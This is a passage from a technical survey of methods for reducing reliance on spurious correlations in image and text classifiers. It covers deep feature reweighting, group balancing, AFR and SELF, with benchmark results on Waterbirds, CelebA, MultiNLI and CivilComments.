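The L1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. Waterbirds has at most 532 balanced images for 2,048 features, so an unpenalised classifier could fit those images using features that match the labels only by chance. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

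Averaging lets the method use more of the larger groups, since each draw contains different examples from them. Averaging the weights is the same as averaging the ten classifiers' scores, because the score is a weighted sum. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% and an average of three reached 88.6%.

### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives test accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues, in per cent. The mean weights each group by its share of the training set.

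| Benchmark | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Mean, ERM | Mean, DFR | Mean, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 88.9 |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 41 points on CelebA but only 9 on MultiNLI. Mean accuracy fell by less than one point on MultiNLI and by four to five points on the other three. On Waterbirds, accuracy on images whose background matches the bird must have fallen by about four points or more, since those images carry most of the weight in the mean. This is the same trade-off as in the two-feature example.

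Group DRO, which trains the whole network while putting more weight on the groups with the highest loss, did about as well as DFR. The two were within about a point and a half of each other on three benchmarks, and DFR was three points behind on MultiNLI.

The two methods used different data, however. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs them only for the validation set. But DFR fits its last layer on the validation examples, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a version of DFR that draws its balanced subset from the training set, so that both methods have the same information. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments, below Group DRO on every benchmark. Much of DFR's success therefore depends on examples the network has not already fitted. Hill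 and colleagues examine why such held-out data can help even when the groups are imbalanced.

Retraining more of the network on balanced data also works less well. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced different numbers of layers with randomly initialised ones and trained those on the balanced validation data.

| Retrained part | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
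| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last residual block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The ResNet-50 in the bottom row learned everything from the small balanced set, so its result is not evidence against fine-tuning. When the team instead started from ImageNet weights and fine-tuned all the layers on the balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Neither network had trained on the correlated data, so these experiments don't show how fine-tuning all the layers on balanced data affects a network that already relies on the shortcut.

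### Had the network already learned the core feature?

The Waterbirds network trained on a 100% correlation scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images and 94% when the backgrounds were plain grey. On the grey test images, a network trained on decorrelated images scored 94.7%, and one trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to recognise birds almost as well as the other two, despite training with a perfect shortcut.

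The same pattern appears when the background is the label and the bird is the shortcut. After training on data in which the two were 100% correlated, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images of the background alone. Therefore, the network's errors on ordinary Waterbirds images do not come from a fixed preference for backgrounds.

For a more direct test of DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on data with the minority groups removed, then retrained only the last layer on a balanced set that included those groups.

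| Benchmark | Worst group before DFR | Worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

The frozen layers must have contained most of the information needed for the minority groups, but they may have had it from the start, because all these networks were pretrained. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but not on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 88.7%. Good results on Waterbirds therefore show mainly that fine-tuning on correlated images does not destroy features learned from ImageNet. They are weak evidence that a network learns the core feature when a shortcut is present.

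Networks that start from random weights avoid this problem. On CelebA, such a network had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8% before DFR and 85.0% afterwards, so it had learned a good deal about hair colour from the biased data. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this weaker result to the small training set, which has fewer than 5,000 images, too few to train a good ResNet-50 from scratch. The shortcut may also have contributed. Training a network from scratch on the same number of decorrelated images would help separate the two explanations.

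#### Dominoes and coloured digits

The Dominoes experiments, which include the two-digit images mentioned earlier, also start from random weights. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which is the shortcut, and a harder picture in the bottom half, which determines the label. The harder picture is a 7 or 9 in one version, a coat or dress in another, and a car or truck from CIFAR-10 in the third. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on each version with the shortcut matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

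Blanking out the top half of the image may not remove its influence on the network, because an all-black half looks more like a 1 than a 0 (a 1 has fewer white pixels). The team therefore also fitted a probe for the correct label, using balanced data.

With a perfect shortcut, all three networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The probe could still decode the core feature with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the vehicles. For the clothes, however, features from a network trained only on the top halves, which had never seen a coat or a dress, reached 92.1%, about as high as features from the network trained on full images. The two sets of features were also about equally good for the vehicles, but the top-half features reached only 61.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only the digits, where the full-image features reached 99% and the top-half features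 92.5%, show that a network learned more about the core feature because it was in the training images.

The evidence is much stronger when the shortcut is imperfect. At correlations of 95% and 99%, decoding beat the top-half baseline for all three pairings and nearly matched a network trained on the core pictures alone, even though only one training image in a hundred contradicted the shortcut at 99%. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which the network fails to learn the core feature only when exceptions to the shortcut are extremely rare.

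An experiment with coloured digits covers the range between these correlations. It trains a small convolutional network, with five pairs of digits as the labels and five colours as the shortcut.

| Colour matches label in training | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
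| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

DFR stays within three points of the uncorrelated network up to a correlation of 95% but falls well short of it at higher correlations. A very strong shortcut therefore reduces how much of the core feature last-layer retraining can recover, although retraining still recovers far more than one would expect from the 0%. As with Dominoes, some of the 77.3% may come from features that the network learned for another purpose.

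### Better features or better weights?

If standard training already produces good core features, methods such as Group DRO might work only because they learn a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. DFR refits the last layer of every network, so any remaining difference in worst-group accuracy should come from the features.

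On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6% before DFR. After DFR, the network from standard training reached 91.1% and the one from Group DRO 90%. The team repeated the comparison on CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments, satellite images and chest X-rays, and also tested methods that weight examples by the size of their class or group. The X-ray data lacked the training group labels that some of the methods need. After DFR, no method beat standard training by more than one or two points on any dataset. Group DRO even had an advantage in the comparison, because the team tuned its settings for worst-group accuracy but did not do so for standard training.

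The best Group DRO networks also gained nothing from DFR, except on the satellite images, where retraining additionally adapts the network to photographs from later years. So Group DRO appears to find a nearly optimal last layer by itself. DFR measures only how well a linear classifier can predict the label from a network's features, so the two kinds of network may still have different features.

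Architecture and pretraining made a much larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks each on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 each on the satellite images and X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher mean accuracy before DFR also had higher worst-group accuracy after it, and the relationship was close to linear. Convolutional networks and vision transformers followed the same trend. The best results came from ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories and then fine-tuned on the standard version. After ordinary training and then DFR on each benchmark, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

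Regularisation mostly changed the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it. Early stopping helped several methods before DFR but made little difference afterwards. But some forms of data augmentation harmed the features. For example, erasing random rectangles from the images lowered the result on Waterbirds, possibly because a rectangle can hide a whole bird but seldom a whole background.

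DFR does not always help. On chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. DFR often failed to improve on standard training there, and Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layer may already have weighted the features well.

### Information that may not reach the last layer

DFR can use only the features that reach the last layer. A network might compute a useful core feature in an early layer and then discard it because the shortcut is enough to predict the label. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fitted the final classifier on features from every layer of a ResNet-50.

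Their method joins the features from all layers into one list and fits a linear classifier on balanced data with a group-lasso penalty, which can set all of a feature's weights to zero together. It then keeps the small fraction of features with the largest weights and fits a new classifier on them with balanced validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, on Waterbirds, CelebA and HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images.

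| Dataset | DFR, last layer only | DFR, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7% | 88.6 ± 0.5% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 ± 2.6% | 69.7 ± 1.8% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.9 ± 0.5% |

These gains are modest. The all-layer result on CelebA is about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone, and the gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the extra features lowered accuracy. Hameed and colleagues point out that ImageNet features already do well there, which explains why there was little to gain but not why accuracy fell.

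The experiment also does not measure whether the network discards core features. A larger and more varied set of features could help even if the last layer had lost nothing important, and most of the selected features came from the later layers. A direct test would compare how accurately a probe predicts the same core feature from successive layers. For now, the loss of information before the last layer is a plausible limit on DFR, and the results on coloured digits suggest that it matters most when the shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly.

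### Do the benchmarks still separate methods?

Recent work still reports Waterbirds scores, but often with much stronger pretrained networks. *A²* (2026), a paper on how well vision transformers locate objects, includes results for DINOv2, a family of transformers pretrained on unlabelled images. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% with the small version and 94.0% with the medium-sized one. A baseline that cropped the centre of each image did slightly better, at 94.9%, using the largest version and no group labels. The paper attributes this to the dataset's bias towards birds near the centre, which means that cropping removes much of the background.

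A strong network does not solve Waterbirds without some form of correction. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a ConvNeXt version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The model classified the birds "zero-shot", meaning without training on Waterbirds, by comparing each image with descriptions of the labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 47.2% and its average accuracy was 75.3%. The correlation in the Waterbirds training set therefore cannot have caused this gap.

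| Network | Method | Worst group, Waterbirds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DFR | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt Large | DFR | 97.2% | Izmailov and colleagues |
| DINOv2, small | DFR | 90.4% | *A²* |
| DINOv2, medium | DFR | 94.0% | *A²* |
| DINOv2, small | Centre crop | 78.7% | *A²* |
| DINOv2, largest | Centre crop | 94.9% | *A²* |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | Zero-shot | 47.2% | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* |

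Waterbirds can still distinguish methods that correct for the shortcut from standard training (ERM), but it is much less useful for ranking the good methods. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that many methods clearly outperform ERM on the full dataset. However, when Kirichenko and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and augmentation for the first stage of DFR, the final worst-group accuracy ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%, a spread more than three times the gap between DFR and Group DRO in their main comparison. Changing the network can matter more than changing the method. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning. In their experiments, a ConvNeXt Large that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 94% with DFR, and fine-tuning it on the Waterbirds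 training set added only 0.3 points.

Improvements can also be specific to one benchmark. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whitened the features before fitting the last layer, making them uncorrelated with equal variance in every direction. In the maximum-margin theory, if the features have variance λₖ along direction k, a contribution of typical size vₖ to the score adds vₖ²/λₖ to the squared length of the weight vector. The classifier therefore favours directions in which the features vary a lot, and these may include the shortcut. Whitening removes this preference by making every λₖ equal to 1. The rescaling in ordinary DFR does not remove it, because the features remain correlated.

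Whitening improved DFR on Waterbirds but made no statistically significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature in this sense, and that a classifier may sometimes need them to judge entailment.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* compares a broader set of 22 methods, but only on ResNet-50 and BERT. Worst-group accuracy varied across methods on all four benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points on CelebA, 10.9 on MultiNLI, 8.1 on CivilComments and 5.3 on Waterbirds. The best method differed between benchmarks, with DFR leading on CelebA, Group DRO on MultiNLI and CivilComments, and a method called LISA on Waterbirds.

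The paper also measures how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the shortcut. Its statistic, K, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a group-weighted model assigns to the correct labels in the worst group to the probability that a standard model assigns to them. K was 2.39 on CelebA, 1.32 on Waterbirds and 1.00 on CivilComments, but −0.15 on MultiNLI, where the group-weighted model did slightly worse than the standard one. A method can therefore score well on MultiNLI for reasons largely unrelated to negation words. If K captures what the benchmarks measure, those with similar values should rank methods similarly. MultiNLI also failed this test.

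Even a valid benchmark may not predict how well a method performs on another dataset. In earlier published results that the paper reanalyses, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts.

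## Ablations: which properties of the data and the weighting produce the gain

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) differs from standard training in several ways. It trains the last layer on examples that the network has not already fitted, with classes of equal size and groups of equal size within each class. To find out which of these properties raises worst-group accuracy, researchers have run *ablations*, experiments that change one property and hold the others fixed. Most of the gain comes from the group proportions, although an early result seemed to contradict this.

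### A gain from equally imbalanced data

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) considered the case of a fixed training set with no group labels. They split each training set at random, trained the whole network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%. In both stages they drew examples from each class equally often. A random split leaves the same group imbalance in both parts, so the last layer should have had no better evidence against the shortcut than the network did. The table compares the retrained network's worst-group accuracy with that of a network trained on the whole set.

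| Benchmark | Whole set, no retraining | 95/5 split, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 ± 3.2% | 72.4 ± 3.5% |
| CelebA | 66.3 ± 3.2% | 74.1 ± 2.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2 ± 2.7% | 80.7 ± 1.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4 ± 2.4% | 64.4 ± 1.1% |

LaBonte and colleagues called this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels. They also claim a gain on Waterbirds, but this is doubtful because these figures show none, and the 77.4% listed elsewhere in the paper is the best result from four ways of splitting the data. They suggest that on MultiNLI the network needed the examples that the split removed.

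Retraining the last layer on examples already used to train the network gave almost no improvement (66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments). Held-out data therefore seemed to help for a reason other than group balance.

### Neural collapse and maximum margins

Hill and colleagues first tried to explain the result with *neural collapse*, a late stage of training in which the features of all examples in a class converge on the class average. Majority groups dominate these averages, so the last layer could separate the classes by the shortcut. Earlier work had found collapse only on training data, so the features of held-out examples would still vary. Gradient descent on those examples would then move the new last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which under certain conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

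They measured collapse with the quantity

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. NC₁ compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, and it reaches 0 when collapse is complete. For a ResNet-50, each matrix has 100,352 rows, and the exact calculation would take 150 GiB of memory. Hill and colleagues therefore estimated the trace from a few random vectors z, using the fact that zᵀAz equals the trace of A on average.

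By the NC₁ measure, the networks had not collapsed. NC₁ fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its value on the training data was within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

However, NC₁ may understate how far the features that reach the last layer have collapsed. It was computed on 100,352 values, which are a ResNet-50's 2,048 features at each of 49 image positions, but the last layer receives only each feature's average over those positions. Differences in where a bird appears would count as variation in NC₁ but largely disappear in the average.

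The evidence against the second half of the hypothesis is stronger. Hill and colleagues fitted a maximum-margin classifier to the same held-out features and compared its direction with that of the retrained last layer. The two directions had not converged even after ten times the usual number of steps. This is consistent with the theory, whose worst-case bound on the difference shrinks only as ln(ln t)/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces that bound by about a fifth.

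They also checked whether groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out set had higher test accuracy. The correlations were about 0.28 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI and close to zero on CivilComments. With only three random seeds, these are rough estimates. But the last layer never gets near the maximum-margin solution, so that solution is very unlikely to explain its accuracy.

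### Group balance in the held-out data

Hill and colleagues then varied the group balance by setting the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. They set this ratio separately for the training data and the held-out data, and kept the classes equal in size and the total amount of data fixed. For comparison, they trained networks on both sets combined, so that retraining would not have the advantage of more data.

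Last-layer retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data, and the reverse also held. Retraining at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. The average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, about 0.80 on MultiNLI and about 0.74 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always the best choice. A Swin transformer gave similar results to the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA.

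The free lunch also disappeared when Hill and colleagues left the classes in their natural proportions in both stages. On all four benchmarks, retraining then gave worst-group accuracy below that of standard training or within one standard deviation of it. They attribute the original gains on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. Drawing equally from each class damages a network during long training on these datasets, for reasons explained below, and retraining the last layer repaired the damage. A 2024 result from LaBonte and colleagues supports this explanation. With a better way of balancing the classes and no last-layer retraining, they reached 77.6% on CivilComments, which accounts for most of the gain from 60.2% to 80.7%.

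Results on Waterbirds can also mislead because the dataset's validation set has a different balance from its training set. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. Many papers retrain the last layer on half of this set, where the background already does not predict the type of bird. The 2023 experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, which used half of each validation set, show the effect. All rows below start from a network trained with equal sampling of the classes.

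| Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Retrained, natural proportions | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Retrained, equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Retrained, equal groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Retraining on natural proportions helped only on Waterbirds, the one benchmark where those proportions are already decorrelated. On CelebA, it lowered performance by 24 points because it undid the original network's class balancing. Balancing the classes was enough on Waterbirds, where it also balanced the groups, but it changed nothing on MultiNLI, where the classes were already the same size.

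### What class balancing changes

Class balancing produced most of the gain on CivilComments and a good part of it on CelebA, but this is weak evidence that the networks learned to rely less on the shortcut. By Bayes' rule, weighting one class r times as much in the loss multiplies the odds of that class by r for every input. The best classifier for the weighted data is therefore the best classifier for the unweighted data with ln r added to its log-odds, which moves its threshold but doesn't change its response to the shortcut.

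In CelebA's validation set, people who are not blond outnumber blond people by 5.5 to one, so balancing the classes adds ln 5.5, or 1.70, to every score for "blond". Suppose the old classifier gave a blond man a 30% probability of being blond. Balancing raises the odds from 0.43 to 2.36 and the probability to 70%, so the classifier now labels him correctly even though its use of gender hasn't changed. Blond women still outnumber blond men by about 16 to one in the class-balanced data, an imbalance that only group balancing removes.

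This argument holds exactly for a classifier that fits its data optimally. Retraining the last layer on a few thousand examples may change its other weights as well as the threshold. Still, the mean accuracies are consistent with a moved threshold. On CivilComments, mean accuracy fell from 92.0% under standard training to 87.1% after class-balanced retraining, as one would expect if the network had begun to label more harmless comments as toxic.

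### Balancing groups without group labels

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) tries to balance the groups by using the network's own errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80% of the training set in the standard way. They then retrain the last layer on the other 20%, with the weights

μᵢ = β_y · exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β_y · exp(−γp̂ⱼ)

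p̂ᵢ is again the first network's probability for the correct label, β_y is 1 divided by the class size, and γ sets the strength of the weighting. The example weights stay fixed during last-layer retraining. A penalty can keep the new last layer close to the old one, which limits overfitting.

Take γ = 4.4 and two Waterbirds images with invented probabilities. The network is confident and right about a landbird on land (p̂ = 0.99) but misclassifies a waterbird on land (p̂ = 0.10):

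exp(−4.4 × 0.99) = 0.0128 and exp(−4.4 × 0.10) = 0.644

The second number is 50 times the first. Landbirds also outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to one, so the misclassified waterbird counts about 166 times as much as the landbird. A waterbird on land would count 62 times as much if the weights made the groups exactly equal. But AFR would count a waterbird on land only 3.3 times as much as the landbird if the network classified it correctly with p̂ = 0.99.

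These weights come close to balancing the four groups on Waterbirds. With γ = 4.4, landbirds on land make up 73% of the data but 23% of the total weight, while landbirds on water go from 4% to 15%, waterbirds on land from 1% to 31%, and waterbirds on water from 22% to 31%. The held-out 20% should contain only about 11 waterbirds on land, so these few images receive nearly a third of the total weight.

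AFR needs held-out data because, after standard training, p̂ is close to 1 for nearly every training example, so weights computed on the training data would be nearly equal within each class. The network's errors reveal the minority groups only on examples it has not fitted. This reason differs from the one Hill and colleagues first proposed.

The exact weighting formula matters little. Replacing exp(−γp̂) with (1 − p̂)^γ or p̂^(−γ) gave worst-group accuracies of 89.3% and 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.4 ± 1.1% for the original. The strength of the weighting, set by γ, matters more. In short runs without the penalty, accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% with γ = 2 and 61.0% with γ = 8, while Waterbirds did best with γ at 4 or above.

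CelebA also shows that AFR cannot always balance the groups. The network makes many errors on both blond women and blond men, and there are far more blond women, so AFR gives blond men too little weight when γ is low. At higher values, it gives blond women so much weight that accuracy on other groups drops. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to balance the weights as well as possible using the label and the first network's predictions, but it could not equalise the groups either. With tuning, AFR reached 82.0% on CelebA. Weights computed from the true groups gave 86% on the same held-out data, so imperfect guesses about the groups probably account for much of AFR's shortfall.

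#### Selecting examples by disagreement

The 2023 paper by LaBonte and colleagues also introduced selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which looks for minority examples by comparing the final network's predictions with those of a copy saved early in training. It selects the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples on which the two differ most, obtains labels for them, and fine-tunes the existing last layer on them, sampling the classes equally.

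Disagreement between the early and final networks can identify minority examples regardless of which network relies more on the shortcut. Suppose both networks compute the same core feature c and shortcut feature s, but one puts δ more weight on c and δ less on s. Their scores then differ by δ(c − s). When c and s have equal size, this difference is zero if they point to the same label and 2δc if they point to opposite labels. Methods that look for an early network's errors assume that the early network relies more on the shortcut, but on CivilComments worst-group accuracy fell as training continued.

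SELF reached worst-group accuracies of 93.0% on Waterbirds, 83.9% on CelebA, 79.1% on CivilComments and 70.7% on MultiNLI, all within about three points of DFR. Group balance does not fully explain these results. On CelebA, blond men made up only about 2% of the examples selected by disagreement and 25% of those selected because the final network misclassified them, but worst-group accuracy was about the same (84% and 85%). On CivilComments, selecting misclassified examples drew 51% of the data from the worst group but reached only 64% worst-group accuracy, while selecting by disagreement drew 24% and reached 79%.

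A likely reason is that many misclassified examples are mislabelled or too hard. On CivilComments, the last layer could fit fewer than 1% of the misclassified examples it trained on. Choosing 20 to 500 examples at random also worked surprisingly well, reaching 80.2 ± 6.4% on CelebA, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. Some of this difference may come from tuning, since LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose the number of examples and the learning rate for SELF but did not tune ordinary retraining. So neither SELF nor AFR is entirely free of group labels.

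### Balancing while the whole network trains

Balancing is less reliable when all the layers can change. In their 2024 paper, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned a ConvNeXt-V2 on the image benchmarks and BERT on CivilComments, and compared three ways of balancing the classes:

- *Removal* (or subsetting) discards examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size.
- *Upsampling* keeps all the data but draws examples from each class equally often.
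- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

All three methods give the classes equal weight overall, but their results differed greatly. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but by the end the networks did no better than those trained without balancing.

LaBonte and colleagues believe that overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class caused the collapse. On CelebA, for example, a blond man's photo comes up 5.7 times as often under upsampling as a photo of someone who is not blond. The network can memorise the 1,387 photos of blond men without learning anything that helps with new ones. The collapse also fits the theory that example weights lose their influence once a network fits its training data. Long training probably made the collapse more severe, since these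 networks trained for about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

Using group labels does not prevent the collapse. Hill and colleagues upsampled and upweighted groups instead of classes and saw the same decline on CelebA and CivilComments, and upweighting groups also failed on MultiNLI. Retraining only the last layer avoided the problem. On CelebA, a network trained with upweighted classes did very poorly, but class-balanced retraining of its last layer brought it within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network. The frozen features were evidently still good, and the damage was mainly in the last layer.

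#### Why removing data can hurt

Removing examples from the larger class avoids repeating the same minority examples. It was the best method on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, but the worst on Waterbirds. The results differ because the larger class also contains a small group in Waterbirds, but not in CelebA. Balancing the classes in CelebA removes about 114,000 people who are not blond, a class in which men and women are about equally common. It keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

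The number of minority images is only part of the explanation, though. Removing data until the groups are equal leaves 56 images in each Waterbirds group, so there are again 56 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Hill and colleagues found that this works well. The minority images now make up half of the data, compared with about 5% under the earlier procedure.

#### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues combined removal and upsampling in a method they call *mixture balancing*, which removes part of the larger class and then draws equally from each class. In CivilComments, non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.85 to one, so upsampling alone would draw each toxic comment nearly eight times as often as each non-toxic one. Cutting the ratio to 3:1 first reduces this to three times as often.

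This gave the best worst-group accuracy of the methods compared on CivilComments (77.6%) and Waterbirds (81.1%, with a ratio of 2:1). On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did less well than removal. On all three datasets, choosing the method and ratio by worst-*class* accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices as using worst-group accuracy.

Idrissi and colleagues made the case for such simple methods in 2022 by showing that balancing the classes can approach the results of much more complicated corrections. They advised against removing data to balance classes, and they saw upsampling collapse only in a synthetic problem with a linear classifier. LaBonte and colleagues attribute upsampling's success in Idrissi's experiments on real data to extensive tuning with group labels. Stopping early may avoid most of the collapse, but the stopping point also has to be tuned.

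#### Larger networks

The choice of balancing method also affects whether larger networks have higher worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. With a suitable method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased, with the worst declines on CivilComments.

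This qualifies the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that wider networks did worse on minority groups when trained with group weights. Their networks were variants of one small architecture. In the 2024 experiments, all the networks were pretrained, and even some that fitted every training example continued to improve with size. But accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit the training set, and on CelebA, balancing raised the accuracy of ResNets without changing how it varied with size.

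### The number and share of minority examples

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues measured how worst-group accuracy depends on the amount of minority data. They started with a group-balanced held-out set and replaced part of the worst group or groups with other examples of the same class, which kept the total number of examples and the class balance constant. In the table, 100% means groups of equal size, and the top row shows the network before retraining.

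| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 12.5% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

The paper reports that the first 25% of worst-group data produces 67% of the total gain on average, but the accuracies it lists give an average of 56%. Neither average is very informative, because the four curves have different shapes.

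Worst-group accuracy responds most steeply on Waterbirds. The held-out set is so small that no minority images were left at 2.5%, and retraining lowered worst-group accuracy by 19 points. New data in which the shortcut always works can thus make the last layer rely on it more. Accuracy returned to its starting level at about 25% and kept rising up to full balance.

On CelebA, the group-balanced set had only 92 photos from each group. With only about two blond men left in the set, worst-group accuracy was still 17 points higher than before retraining, which must be mainly an effect of class balance. Increasing the number of blond men to 23 added another 17 points, and the remaining 69 photos added about ten. The first few counterexamples therefore raise accuracy much more than later ones, but accuracy was still rising when the groups reached equal size.

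For CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues varied the toxic comments that mention an identity, the worst group under standard training, and the curve is nearly flat. But this is the larger of the two toxic groups, so the curve does not show the effect of varying a minority group in which the shortcut misleads. On MultiNLI, the whole range is one point, less than the variation between runs.

This experiment changes both the number and the share of minority examples, but comparing it with class-balanced retraining on CelebA helps separate their effects. LaBonte and colleagues used all of the roughly 91 blond men in half of the validation set but balanced only the classes. Blond men made up 3% of the examples the last layer was trained on, and worst-group accuracy was 71.1 ± 2.4%. In the experiment above, 23 blond men made up 6% of a much smaller set, and worst-group accuracy was 78.2 ± 1.7%.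 Both experiments started from networks trained without class balancing. A quarter as many counterexamples gave a better result because the set contained fewer examples that fit the spurious correlation.

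## Experiments with planted cues: when fine-tuning leaves the shortcut in use

Most of the results so far are worst-group accuracies, not measurements of reliance. Reliance is easiest to measure when researchers have planted the shortcut themselves. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana and colleagues add a 3 × 3 pixel box to photographs from CIFAR-10, and the position of the box encodes which of the ten classes the photograph belongs to.

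Lubana and colleagues first train a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, 60% to 90% of which carry a box, and then fine-tune it on 2,500 other images without boxes. They test it on four kinds of images: those with no box, a box in the correct position, a box in a random position, or a correct box on a photograph from a randomly chosen class. In the last condition only the box is informative, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates.

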